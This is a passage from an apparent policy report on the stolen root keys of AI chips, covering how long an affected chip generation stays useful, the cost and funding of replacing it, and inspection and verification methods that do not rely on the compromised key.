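The formula assumes that sales of affected chips stop. Vendors tend to replace chips with newer ones within a few years, even without a compromise. Nvidia's H100 began shipping in late 2022, and by January 2026 it brought in less than 10% of the company's AI revenue, according to The Decoder. But if a vendor used one root key for several product lines, the newest chips would be affected too, and the decline would not begin until the factory switched keys, which could take years if nobody noticed the theft.

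A shared key would also make the starting share larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia chips made up more than 66% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025. Nobody has shown that all of those chips trust a single key, but if they did, their share would fall to about 25% after one year and 10% after two, with total capacity growing 2.6-fold a year.

Growth in the supply of AI chips could also slow. Spending on AI chips and data centres was heading for almost $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Epoch AI warned that there was no guarantee of rapid growth after that. TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. A war there could cut off most of the supply of new chips, and the affected generation would then keep its share for years. A state that had saved a stolen key for such a war would be using it while new chips were scarce.

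### How many chips one training run needs

A share of world capacity says nothing about what the old chips can do. For that, a regulator needs to know how many chips would be enough for a particular training run:

chips = total operations / (operations per second × utilisation × seconds)

Suppose the run takes 10^26 operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, but training might use only 40% of that on average because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Each chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations, so the run needs about 32,000 H100s, regardless of how much computing power the rest of the world has.

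An owner with fewer chips could train for longer, and a full year of training would require about 8,000. Using 8-bit numbers roughly doubles an H100's speed, which could halve the number of chips needed in either case if the developers kept the training stable. Larger training runs would need more chips. The largest run of known size in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, and matching it in 90 days would require about 160,000 H100s.

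Fleets of these sizes are no longer unusual. The largest AI data centre had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest data centre had been doubling every seven months. A fleet of 32,000 H100s is about 0.16% of the capacity sold by the end of 2025.

Nvidia's Hopper chips show that a generation can become a small share of world computing capacity and still be numerous enough for many large training runs. Nvidia said that it had shipped 4 million H100s and similar H200s outside China by October 2025, a figure that Epoch AI found broadly consistent with the company's revenue. These chips made up about 20% of world capacity at the end of that year. If capacity grew 2.6-fold again over the next year, their share would fall to about 8%, but they could still support more than 120 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations.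 However, most of the chips belong to law-abiding owners, and each run would need 32,000 of them in one place with fast enough connections.

### How better algorithms extend a chip's life

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, for example through better model designs and training data. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a wide range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the computation needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, compared with 1.8 for halving every 14 months.

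If this continues, a fleet of fixed size becomes more capable each year. The table starts with the 10^26-operation training run and shows how many H100s would be needed to train an equally capable model in later years.

| Years from now | If efficiency doubles each year | If efficiency triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 16,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 3,600 |
| 3 | 4,000 | 1,200 |

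Physical wear would not come close to cancelling out these efficiency gains. If a state started with 100,000 ungoverned H100s and lost 10% of them each year, more than double the crude rate from Titan, it would have about 73,000 after three years. If efficiency tripled each year over that period, the remaining chips could do work that would have taken almost 2 million H100s at the start. Two thirds of the chips would have to fail every year to offset that rate of improvement.

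The gain may be smaller for several reasons. Some improvements depend on features of newer hardware, such as 4-bit arithmetic, so an H100 cannot make full use of them. The leading companies also keep many methods secret. Gains measured on small models may not carry over to larger ones, or vice versa. A state with good researchers would still make some progress on its own, and published research would help it make more.

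Laws often use a fixed number of operations to decide which models need oversight, and a regulator could do the same to decide how many ungoverned chips are too many. Efficiency gains make a fixed number less useful over time. If training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today and efficiency triples each year, it will take about 10^25 in two years, and a fleet that once looked too small to train one could be big enough.

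### Running models on old chips

An owner of ungoverned chips could also use them to run a model that someone else had trained. Generating one token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word, takes about two operations for each of the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. Chips running a model often spend most of their time fetching data from memory. If an H100 ran at only 10% of its top speed for this reason, it would produce about 500 tokens a second.

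At 50 tokens a second for each copy of the model, 1,000 H100s could run 10,000 copies at once, and the 32,000 from the training example could run 320,000. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill 100 gigabytes, so even a single copy would need at least two H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Separate copies have little need to communicate, so a smuggler with chips scattered over 20 small sites could run a model that they could never have trained.

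Good models are also easy to get. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best downloadable models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. It also found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them, which gives owners another reason to keep old chips running.

Measured by share of world capacity, however, old chips may lose importance faster for running AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, than for training. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Newer chips have more and faster memory and better connections to each other, which a count of operations leaves out. At that rate, if the affected generation began with 40% of this capacity, its share would be about 9% after one year and 2% after two, though its owners could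 still run as many agents as before.

### Which measure fits which aim

The relative measure suits export controls that aim to keep a rival behind. A rival limited to 100,000 ungoverned chips would fall further behind competitors that multiplied their capacity by 2.6 each year, even if every one of its chips ran perfectly. Epoch AI estimates that frontier developers have also been increasing the computation in their largest language-model training runs about fivefold a year. A developer that started at 10^26 operations and kept up that pace for two years would be using 25 times as much computation as someone who could never go beyond 10^26.

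However, the ungoverned chips' share of world capacity can understate how much they matter to one country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate was about 3% of the world's total but roughly a third of China's. If export controls kept new chips out and Chinese factories could not make up the difference, the smuggled chips would remain a large part of China's capacity long after they had become a negligible share of the world's. The regulator should compare the rival's whole fleet, including the ungoverned part, with the fleets it is meant to trail.

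Even if the affected chips fall from 40% to 6% of the total in two years, much of the harm could happen in the first year, while their share is still large. If a rival needed only a few months of parity to develop something important, such as a much better cyberweapon, the decline would come too late.

The absolute measure suits a regime that wants to stop anyone from building a model above some level of danger, for example one that could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Such a model could do just as much damage if someone else had a bigger data centre. For this regime, an affected generation becomes more worrying each year, until so many chips have failed or been destroyed that nobody can assemble enough to build such a model.

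The relative measure could also matter for safety. If governments and companies use their newer chips to find software flaws before attackers do, a model that would have been dangerous in 2027 might do little harm in 2030. This is more plausible for hacking than for biological weapons, because a company can patch its software in days, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months. A regulator could reasonably set different thresholds for the two.

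A leaked root key would do the most harm under a treaty that limited the growth of AI. Suppose several countries agreed to stop building AI data centres and used licences on their existing chips to enforce a cap on training. If the root key then leaked, with g equal to 1, new chips would not dilute the affected generation. It would keep its 40% share until the chips wore out, and anyone who ran them secretly would gain on everyone who obeyed the treaty. The countries could restore the balance by building new governed chips, but they would have to relax the limit they had agreed to.

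## What would it cost to replace the affected chips, and who would pay?

A regulator that could not wait for an old generation of chips to go out of use could try to replace it. Replacing a generation the size of Nvidia's H100 and H200 might cost about $50 billion to $230 billion. Nvidia could make the new chips in one or two quarters, but only if it sold nothing to anyone else. Most of the money would go to owners who already followed the rules, because an owner who wanted ungoverned chips would keep them.

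### The bill for one generation

The cost of a replacement programme is:

cost = chips × (price of an equivalent + new servers + lost computing time − trade-in value)

The H100 and H200 make a good example because Nvidia has nearly finished selling them and outsiders have estimated their sales in detail.

Epoch AI's quarterly estimates total 4.3 million of these chips by October 2025. Adding up the low and high ends of each quarter's range gives 3.6 to 5.1 million, but this range is probably too wide, since an overestimate in one quarter may offset an underestimate in another. These figures and Nvidia's rounded count of 4 million all include chips that have since failed or gone out of use. Buyers paid about $108 billion for the 4.3 million chips, at an average of $25,000 each.

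An "equivalent" could mean the same computing power or the same number of chips. Nvidia's newer B200 costs about $37,000 and can do 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so replacing one H100's worth of capacity costs about $14,600. Replacing the whole generation's capacity would take 1.7 million B200s, which would cost $63 billion and draw about a third less power than the old chips. But an owner whose software is tuned to the old chips, or whose building lacks the liquid cooling that Nvidia's newest racks need, might ask for a new H100 for every old one. Nvidia would then have to make more H100s with a new key. The high case assumes a price of $30,000 per H100, the top of Epoch AI's range for 2025.

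Chip prices leave out servers, networks and buildings, as Epoch AI warns. The low case uses an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a full rack of B200s costs at least $44,000 per chip. That is $7,000 more than the chip alone, which adds $2,800 to the cost of replacing each H100. In the high case, owners replace whole H100 servers instead of unplugging the chips. According to one breakdown that Epoch AI cites, such a server costs about 38% more than its eight chips, which adds $11,400 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. Smaller buyers might pay more. Apple reportedly paid $51,000 to $55,000 per chip for racks of the B300, a later version of the B200.

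The remaining two figures are assumptions. An owner with spare space and power could install the new chips before removing the old ones and lose little computing time, so the low case is a week of lost time at a rental price of $2 an hour, or about $300 per chip. The high case is 60 days at $3 an hour, or about $4,300 per chip.

Trade-in value is what the old chip is worth to whoever takes it back. Reselling an affected chip could put it in the hands of someone who wants to evade the rules. The low case assumes that old chips can keep working in a supervised data centre and are worth $3,000 each. The high case assumes that they are destroyed. If export controls exempted chips inside the United States, the vendor might recover far more by reselling returned chips to American buyers, but some could be smuggled out again.

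| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips to replace | 3.6 million | 5.1 million |
| Price of an equivalent, per old chip | $14,600 | $30,000 |
| New servers | $2,800 | $11,400 |
| Lost computing time | $300 | $4,300 |
| Trade-in value | −$3,000 | $0 |
| Net cost per old chip | $14,700 | $45,700 |
| Total | $53 billion | $233 billion |

As a check, 5 million accelerators at $35,000 each would cost $175 billion before installation, which is within the range. Most of the gap between the two cases comes from the cost per chip, which is three times as high in the high case, while the number of chips is only 1.4 times as high. The regime could therefore save more by negotiating what counts as an equivalent than by counting the chips more accurately.

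Replacing a newer generation would cost more. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had sold 2.5 million B200s and B300s, the main chips of its Blackwell generation, for about $100 billion by October 2025. It has sold many more since. Nvidia reported total revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, and $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion for the next two. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October, of which nearly $20 billion came from Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

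Data centres accounted for 93% of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. If that share held all year, and chips and servers made up 80% of data-centre sales, Blackwell brought in roughly $250 billion, a figure that includes a small amount from older chips. That would bring total spending on Blackwell to about $350 billion, more than three times what buyers paid for the H100 and H200.

### How many quarters of output would replacement take?

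Replacing the chips would also depend on whether the vendor could make enough of them. Dividing the value of the affected generation by the vendor's latest quarterly data-centre revenue gives a rough estimate of how many quarters of output the replacements would take up. That revenue includes networking equipment, such as the cables and switches that connect chips. Epoch AI puts chips and servers at 80–85% of the total in recent years, so the last column of the table uses 80% of the revenue, or about $86 billion a quarter.

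| Affected generation | Value | Quarters of all data-centre revenue | Quarters without networking |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $108 billion | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 5 million chips at $35,000 | $175 billion | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Blackwell, to October 2026 | $350 billion | 3.3 | 4.1 |

These figures assume that every chip Nvidia makes goes to replacements. If Nvidia set aside 25% of its output instead, replacing the H100 and H200 would take about 15 months and replacing Blackwell about four years. During that time, new customers would wait longer and the affected chips would keep running.

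Nvidia could not easily expand production to avoid the choice. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mainly because of multiyear agreements to buy memory. Because Nvidia has to reserve memory years ahead, it probably could not find enough for several million extra chips at short notice.

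The burden of replacement also depends on when the theft is discovered. By the end of 2024, Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s for $90 billion. Its data-centre revenue averaged $29 billion a quarter that fiscal year, so replacing those chips would have taken more than nine months of its output. Two years later, replacing a slightly larger fleet would take about three months because the company has grown. A vendor can replace a generation of chips most easily when it is old, which is also when that generation's share of world capacity has shrunk most.

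### Could owners replace only a security module?

If the stolen key controlled a separate, replaceable part, owners could replace that part and keep the AI chip. Assuming $100 for the part and $100 for labour, 4.3 million swaps would cost about $900 million, less than 2% of the low case for replacing the chips. Even at $1,000 per swap, the total would be only $4.3 billion.

Data-centre engineers already build some servers this way. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes hardware designs, has a standard for a plug-in card that holds a server's management controller and root of trust. That card secures the server, but an AI chip normally checks its own firmware.

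Replacing only the module would help only if the AI chip could not start without the module's approval and did not itself trust the stolen key. The H100 fails the second condition, because it would still accept firmware signed with the stolen key after its owner replaced the separate Microchip controller on its board. Caliptra could not be replaced separately, because designers build it into the silicon of the chip it protects.

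Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are a better fit because they put a secure processor beside the AI chip, but the tamper-resistant enclosure around both makes repair difficult. If a technician could open the enclosure easily, so could the owner. An enclosure that destroyed its contents when opened would turn a $200 repair into a full replacement. The designer could put the secure processor in a compartment that only an inspector could unseal, but would have to do so before manufacture.

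A removable module also gives the owner a new way to cheat, by fitting one that approves everything. To prevent this, the AI chip has to recognise a genuine module, usually by checking a signature with a fused key. Someone could also steal the pairing key that makes those signatures, but it would be less exposed than a firmware key, which the vendor uses for every update. The vendor would use the pairing key only to make new modules and could keep it offline the rest of the time.

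### What earlier replacement programmes cost

RSA, an American security company, faced a smaller version of this problem in 2011. Its SecurID tokens displayed a login code that changed every minute, computed from the time and a secret number inside the token. RSA kept copies of those numbers, much as a chip factory might keep records of chip secrets. In March it disclosed that intruders had stolen information related to the tokens. It did not broadly offer replacements until June, after attackers had used the stolen information against Lockheed Martin, an American arms manufacturer.

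Companies and governments were using about 40 million tokens at the time, and RSA did not try to replace them all. It offered new tokens to customers who used them mainly to protect intellectual property and corporate networks. It offered banks with many retail customers fraud monitoring of their transactions instead. RSA's parent company, EMC, put the cost at $66 million in the second quarter of 2011, or about $1.65 for every token in use. Even the low case for an H100 is almost 9,000 times as much. A chip regime might also sort customers by risk, but the riskiest would be the least likely to accept replacement chips.

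Estonia avoided replacing most of the affected identity cards, which its people use to sign contracts and log in to public services. In August 2017, researchers told the government that the chips in about 750,000 cards, in a country of 1.3 million people, generated weak RSA keys. Anyone with a card's public key could calculate the matching private key for an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 in computing time.

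The same chips could also generate elliptic-curve keys, which did not have the flaw. The government wrote an update that switched the cards to these keys, and it suspended the old certificates in early November. Cardholders could install the update at home or at a service point until the end of March 2018, and almost half a million did.

This worked because nobody had stolen the key that authorised updates, and because cardholders needed a valid certificate to use online services. Only AI chips with a safe spare key and a cooperative owner could be fixed the same way.

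The closest precedent for replacing the chips is the US programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from telephone networks. The government decided that it could not trust hardware already in use and paid owners to replace it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) eventually approved about $5 billion in claims from small carriers. Congress had set aside only $1.9 billion, so the FCC could at first promise most carriers about 40% of their approved claims.

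The shortfall of about $3 billion led to "repeated delays", according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026), until Congress provided the rest in late 2024. Carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By December 2025, they had completed only 13 of the 126 projects. By June 2026, they had completed 53, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) reported, and the FCC had given most of the others more time.

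Supply problems and permits also caused delays. Of the 26 companies that received extensions on 1 May, half blamed the former and seven the latter. One had to relocate a migratory bird's nest, and another flew materials to sites in Alaska by helicopter. Chip owners would have fewer site problems like these, because they keep thousands of chips in one building. But they would have trouble finding workers. A trade group told the FCC that its members were short of skilled labour partly because of demand from data-centre construction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecommunications Providers Struggle to Meet May Rip-and-Replace Deadline* (2026). A chip replacement programme would need many of the same workers.

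Congress covered the shortfall with a Treasury loan and told the FCC to repay it by auctioning radio spectrum. The auction raised about $3.5 billion, of which up to $3.3 billion could go towards the loan (Stan, 2026, *A US spectrum auction just raised $3.5B*). The FCC returned $3.08 billion to the Treasury by September (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum Auction*). A chip regulator would have no spectrum to sell, and the low-case cost of replacing H100s and H200s is about 17 times that loan.

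### Ways to pay

Whoever has to pay to replace the chips if the key is stolen has a reason to prevent the theft, so the choice of payer affects how well the vendor guards the key.

Making the vendor liable gives it the most direct reason to protect the key. Nvidia could pay a large bill. It earned a profit of $65 billion in its latest quarter, which is more than the low case, and the high case would take three and a half quarters of profit at that rate. A smaller chip designer might go bankrupt, and the threat of a bill it could never pay would not make it more careful. Liability would also encourage vendors to use a different root key for each product line, since a single theft would then affect fewer chips.

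The law would have to specify whether the vendor pays after any theft of the key or only if its negligence allowed the theft. Microsoft never found out how hackers obtained its signing key, and a chip owner who had to prove negligence would probably be unable to show how the vendor's key was stolen. If the vendor paid regardless of fault, nobody would need to know. The vendor might object that it built the licensing system only because a government ordered it to. If a government held one share of the key, it would be reasonable for that government to pay part of the cost.

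Buyers may also recover much less under a contract than its terms seem to allow. Estonia's police sued Gemalto, which supplied the identity cards, for €152 million in 2018, alleging that the company had generated some secret keys outside the cards. They settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

Charging the vendor $53 billion or more would give it a much stronger reason not to look for a theft. The regime could reduce the bill for a vendor that reported promptly and increase it for one that concealed what it knew.

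Insurance would spread the cost over time. At the illustrative 1% annual chance of theft used earlier, the expected loss for the H100 and H200 is $530 million a year in the low case and $2.3 billion in the high case, before the insurer adds its costs and profit. An insurer that could lose so much would want to inspect the vault, and could charge less if the vendor split the key among several sites, which would give the vendor a reason to improve its security every year. However, an insured vendor would lose less from a theft, so the insurer would probably insist that the vendor bear part of any loss.

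The larger problem is finding an insurer. House insurance works because few houses burn down in the same year, but one stolen key would affect every chip in a generation at once. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, put worldwide cyber insurance premiums at about $15 billion in 2024, so even the low case would exceed three years of premiums. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has also required its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, and a state is the most likely thief of a root key. Governments might have to insure the largest losses, as some do for terrorism.

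A regime could instead build its own fund by charging a levy on each sale and holding the money in escrow, where neither the vendor nor the regulator can spend it freely. If the key has a 5% chance of being stolen over a chip's life, the expected cost in the low case is about $735 per chip, or 3% of a $25,000 price. A 3% levy on Nvidia's current data-centre revenue would raise about $13 billion a year. At that rate, the fund would take four years to reach $53 billion and 18 to reach $233 billion, so it would fall short if the theft came early.

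The vendor's incentive to protect the key would depend on who received the unspent money in the escrow. If the vendor got its levy back when a generation of chips was retired without a compromise, it would have a financial reason to keep the key safe. If the government kept the balance, the levy would provide no such incentive, because careful and careless vendors would pay the same rate. Part of the money could also go to owners who returned their chips, which would give buyers a reason to keep track of the chips from the start.

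In a public buy-back, the government would purchase the affected chips. The purchases could begin before anyone had settled who was to blame. The vendor would have little reason to hide a theft, but also little reason to prevent one, and it might even profit, since owners would spend much of the money on its new chips. The government could avoid this by paying owners first and recovering the money from the vendor later. It would also have to decide whether to buy chips abroad. American taxpayers might object to compensating a data centre in Malaysia, but most of the chips governed by an export-control regime would be overseas.

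With trade-in credit, the vendor would discount new chips for owners who handed in old ones. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make, so the 1.7 million needed to replace the H100 and H200 would cost the vendor about $11 billion to produce, compared with $63 billion at the selling price. The lower figure applies only if the vendor has spare capacity, because in a shortage each chip given away is one that another customer would have bought at full price.

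A small credit would give the vendor little incentive to protect its key. If a 20% credit persuaded owners to buy new chips two years early, a theft might even increase the vendor's sales. A credit for the full price would give the vendor much the same incentive as liability. With either credit, owners would have to buy from the company that had lost the key, unless its competitors also accepted the credit.

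Owners could fairly pay some of the cost under any of these arrangements, because they would be exchanging old chips for new ones. If an H100 had half its useful life left, charging its owner for the extra years of use would halve the other payer's share of the chip price, but it would also give owners a reason to delay replacement.

### The owners who would not hand in their chips

The most cooperative owners hold most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If the affected generation was spread among owners in the same way, a regulator could agree a replacement timetable for nearly three quarters of the affected computing power with just five companies, though these companies were never likely to install firmware signed with the stolen key.

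Smugglers would refuse to return their chips, because the leak has made those chips more useful to them. If owners returned 90% of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s, 430,000 would remain, enough for 13 of the 32,000-chip training runs described earlier to take place at once. A programme could therefore replace 90% of the chips and still miss nearly all of those the regime was meant to control.

The regulator might not know where to look for the rest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling on its own. At about $35,000 per chip, including the rest of the server, $3 billion would buy roughly 86,000 H100s. Owners of smuggled chips could not claim compensation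 without admitting how they had obtained them.

Raising the payment would not solve this. Destroying most of an affected generation would make the remaining chips scarcer, and buyers who could not get governed chips would bid up the price. Suppose the programme pays $15,000 for an H100 and a smuggler offers $20,000. An owner with 1,000 chips could make an extra $5 million by selling them to the smuggler and reporting a warehouse theft. A flat payment would also make owners most eager to hand in chips that had already failed, since they would get $15,000 for scrap. The programme would have to test each chip and pay much less for broken ones.

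Replacement would still protect honest owners from malicious firmware. It would also make the remaining chips more conspicuous, because a data centre full of H100s would need an explanation once the large cloud companies had stopped using them.

The programme would then have to make sure that returned chips did not go back into use. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reports that a provider in the Huawei and ZTE programme admitted it could not confirm that it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed. It settled for $11,000, less than half the price of one H100. An owner who expected a similar penalty could profit by selling a single chip and claiming to have destroyed it.

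A chip regulator could withhold payment until an inspector had matched the chip's serial number to the sales records, checked that it worked, and watched someone crush the silicon itself. If only the circuit board were crushed, a repair shop might move the chip to another board. If the regulator let returned chips keep working in a supervised data centre to recover some of their value, it would have to pay for guards and regular counts until the last chip stopped working.

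## Can inspections and off-chip checks take over?

If owners let inspectors in, a regime could probably count and locate most of the affected chips within about a year. Proving what those chips compute would take longer, because most of the methods still need research. An expiring licence would have stopped even a chip that nobody could find, which no inspection can do.

Fallback verification means inspections, records and off-chip measurements that do not depend on the compromised key. A regime would need it even during a replacement programme, because the old chips would keep running until their owners received new ones.

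### Five layers that do not use the key

Baker and colleagues sort the ways of checking AI chips into six layers. The first is security features in the chip itself. The next two use separate devices: taps that copy the data travelling between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews but has not had formal peer review.

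A stolen root key undermines the first layer, which requires secure boot, but not the other five. A complete layer has to show whether the owner did the work it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether known data centres did any undeclared work, and whether anyone has a hidden data centre. A cheat needs to defeat only the weakest of these checks, so a regime that counted every chip in every known data centre could still fail because of a hidden one.

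In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart estimated how soon such methods could be in use. They rated a method's feasibility "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "low" if it was politically intractable or very hard to build. The ratings assume that governments would make an effort comparable to the American response to the 11 September 2001 attacks. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

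| Method | What it measures | What it can show | Access it needs | Scher and Thiergart's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | Chips in the racks, against a register | How many chips are at a site that day | Entry to the data hall | High, under 1 year |
| Monitoring of exits | Equipment going in and out | That chips have stayed since the count | Cameras and staff at every exit | High, under 2 years |
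| Power accounting | Electricity use | Whether a site has many extra chips or much undeclared work | Meters and an equipment list | High, 1–3 years for sensors on chips |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Devices on the network, and data they can read | High, 1–3 years for the sensors |
| Network speed limits | Cables and switches | That groups of chips cannot easily train a large model together | Sight of the cabling, but no code | High, 1–2 years |
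| Sealed external device | A chip's activity or communications | Whether the chip follows the rules | Physical access to every chip or server | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Re-running samples | Whether declared results recur | That the declared work took place | Code, data and models | Medium, 1–5 years, and 1–6 for a trusted data centre |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Any violation that enough people know about | Private contact with staff | High, under 1 year |

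### Counting chips

In a basic count, an inspector takes the serial numbers from the vendor's sales records and checks whether those chips are in the data centre. This shows where the chips are but not who uses them. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). A chip there could be where its export papers say and still be used by a Chinese company. In mid-November 2026 the US government began to address this with rules that require overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify their end users.

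Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In late 2024 Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell, which build servers around its chips, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* relays a report by The Information in which five smugglers said Supermicro's checks had not caught them. According to Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, citing the same report, some customers had copied their servers' serial numbers onto other machines, and some smugglers had changed the number in a server's operating system. These claims come from anonymous sources, but copying or changing a serial number in these ways takes little skill.

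Scher and Thiergart say that a determined cheat could defeat basic serial numbers. They suggest giving each chip an identifier that is harder to copy, such as a private key or a pattern of tiny physical variations in the silicon. After a root key theft, a private key would help only if the chip still kept it secret. An inspector could also disconnect a machine from the network and set it a calculation that only a genuine chip of that model could finish in time. This would expose a cheaper chip with a copied label, but not a genuine chip running the thief's firmware.

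An inspector's count starts to go out of date as soon as the inspector leaves. Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said on 30 November 2026 that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*. An inspector who visited the customer in the week of delivery might have found nothing wrong. To cover the time between visits, inspectors could watch the exits, as American and Soviet inspectors did at missile factories from 1988 under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

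*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) compares three ways to check a chip's location. In-person visits are effective but expensive. A video tour directed by an auditor costs less, but the customer could stage it or use AI to fake the footage. The third method is a timed signal from a landmark server, which Avellar suggests using for routine checks, with visits when something looks wrong. This approach might not work after a root key theft, because the timed signal relies on the chip to prove its identity. The regime would then have to make more visits, because its cheapest warning system would no longer be reliable.

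### How many chips does an inspector need to check?

An inspector can learn a lot from a small random sample. If a share p of the chips is missing or altered, each check has a probability of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, and n checks all find nothing with a probability of (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, that probability has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

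If 1% of the chips are bad, this gives 298.1, so the inspector needs 299 checks.

| Share of chips missing or altered | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The size of a large fleet hardly affects these numbers, so 299 checks work about as well for a million chips as for 100,000. But 1% of a larger fleet is more chips. For the 4.3 million H100s and H200s, it would be 43,000, more than the 32,000 in the earlier example of a large training run. Inspectors would need 402 checks to have a 95% chance of noticing that 32,000 were missing or altered.

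The inspector has to draw the sample from the vendor's records rather than the owner's inventory, because an owner who had secretly sold 1,000 chips would leave them off the inventory. The owner also must not learn in advance which chips the inspector will choose, because a cheating owner with a day's warning could put genuine firmware back on all 299 sampled chips.

Most importantly, the inspector must be able to recognise an altered chip without trusting what the chip reports. Altered firmware is much harder to spot than a missing chip, because a chip's firmware is normally identified through attestation, which firmware signed with the stolen key might be able to falsify. If the inspector recognises only a fraction d of the altered chips in the sample, p × d replaces p in the formula. With 1% of chips altered, the inspector would need 498 checks if d were 60%, and 2,995 if it were 10%.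 If d were zero, no number of checks would be enough.

Inspectors could read the firmware directly. If it is in a separate memory chip on the circuit board, an inspector can copy it with their own equipment and compare it with an approved version that the regulator saved before the theft. This shows what the AI chip will load the next time it starts, which may differ from what it is running now. The inspector would therefore have to restart the chip after the check, so that it loads the firmware that was checked, and seal the machine so that the owner can't reinstall the thief's firmware later. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide itself, and that inspectors may have to take some memory apart layer by layer and scan it.

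The time and money needed for inspections depend heavily on the choice of test. At an assumed half an hour per chip, reading the firmware of 299 chips would take about 150 hours of work. If inspectors had to destroy each chip to be sure, testing the same number of H100s would destroy about $7.5 million worth of chips, at $25,000 each. They would probably save destructive tests for a few chips, including any that had failed a non-destructive test.

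### Finding out what the chips compute

The electricity check described earlier is the easiest to carry out. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. Comparing a site's power use with such an estimate is harder when the site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary computers. If an inspector could predict a site's power use only to within 10%, about 10,000 of those 100,000 H100s could do undeclared work without the check detecting them.

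A meter also can't show how much useful calculation the electricity paid for. According to Baker and colleagues, an AI chip may achieve less than 1% of its theoretical speed or around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the software. One of their proposals is to work out how much chip time the declared work should have taken, and compare that with the time the chips were running:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

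Suppose a site runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.25 million chip-hours, leaving 0.95 million unexplained. But if the owner's engineers secretly achieved 50%, the run took only 5 million, and the owner had 2.2 million left for other work. A cautious verifier could assume 50% for everyone, but an honest owner who managed only 40% would then seem to be hiding an extra 1.25 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such owners use their chips more efficiently.

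The 2.2 million chip-hours are far fewer than the 69 million needed for the earlier example of a 10^26-operation training run. But eleven such sites could together supply 69 million in 90 days if their owner found a way to train one model across all of them.

The verifier also has to check that the declared work happened, which it can do by repeating part of it. During training, the owner saves snapshots of the model. The verifier picks random pairs of consecutive snapshots, repeats the training from the first, and checks whether it produces the second. If the owner had invented 30% of the run, a check of ten random segments would include at least one fake segment 97% of the time.

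A cheat could try to pass this test with code that copies finished values out of the supposed training data instead of learning from it. Random starting values and a random order of data would make this harder, but researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Even a perfect match would show only that the declared work was real, so the verifier would still need the chip-hour calculation to rule out undeclared work.

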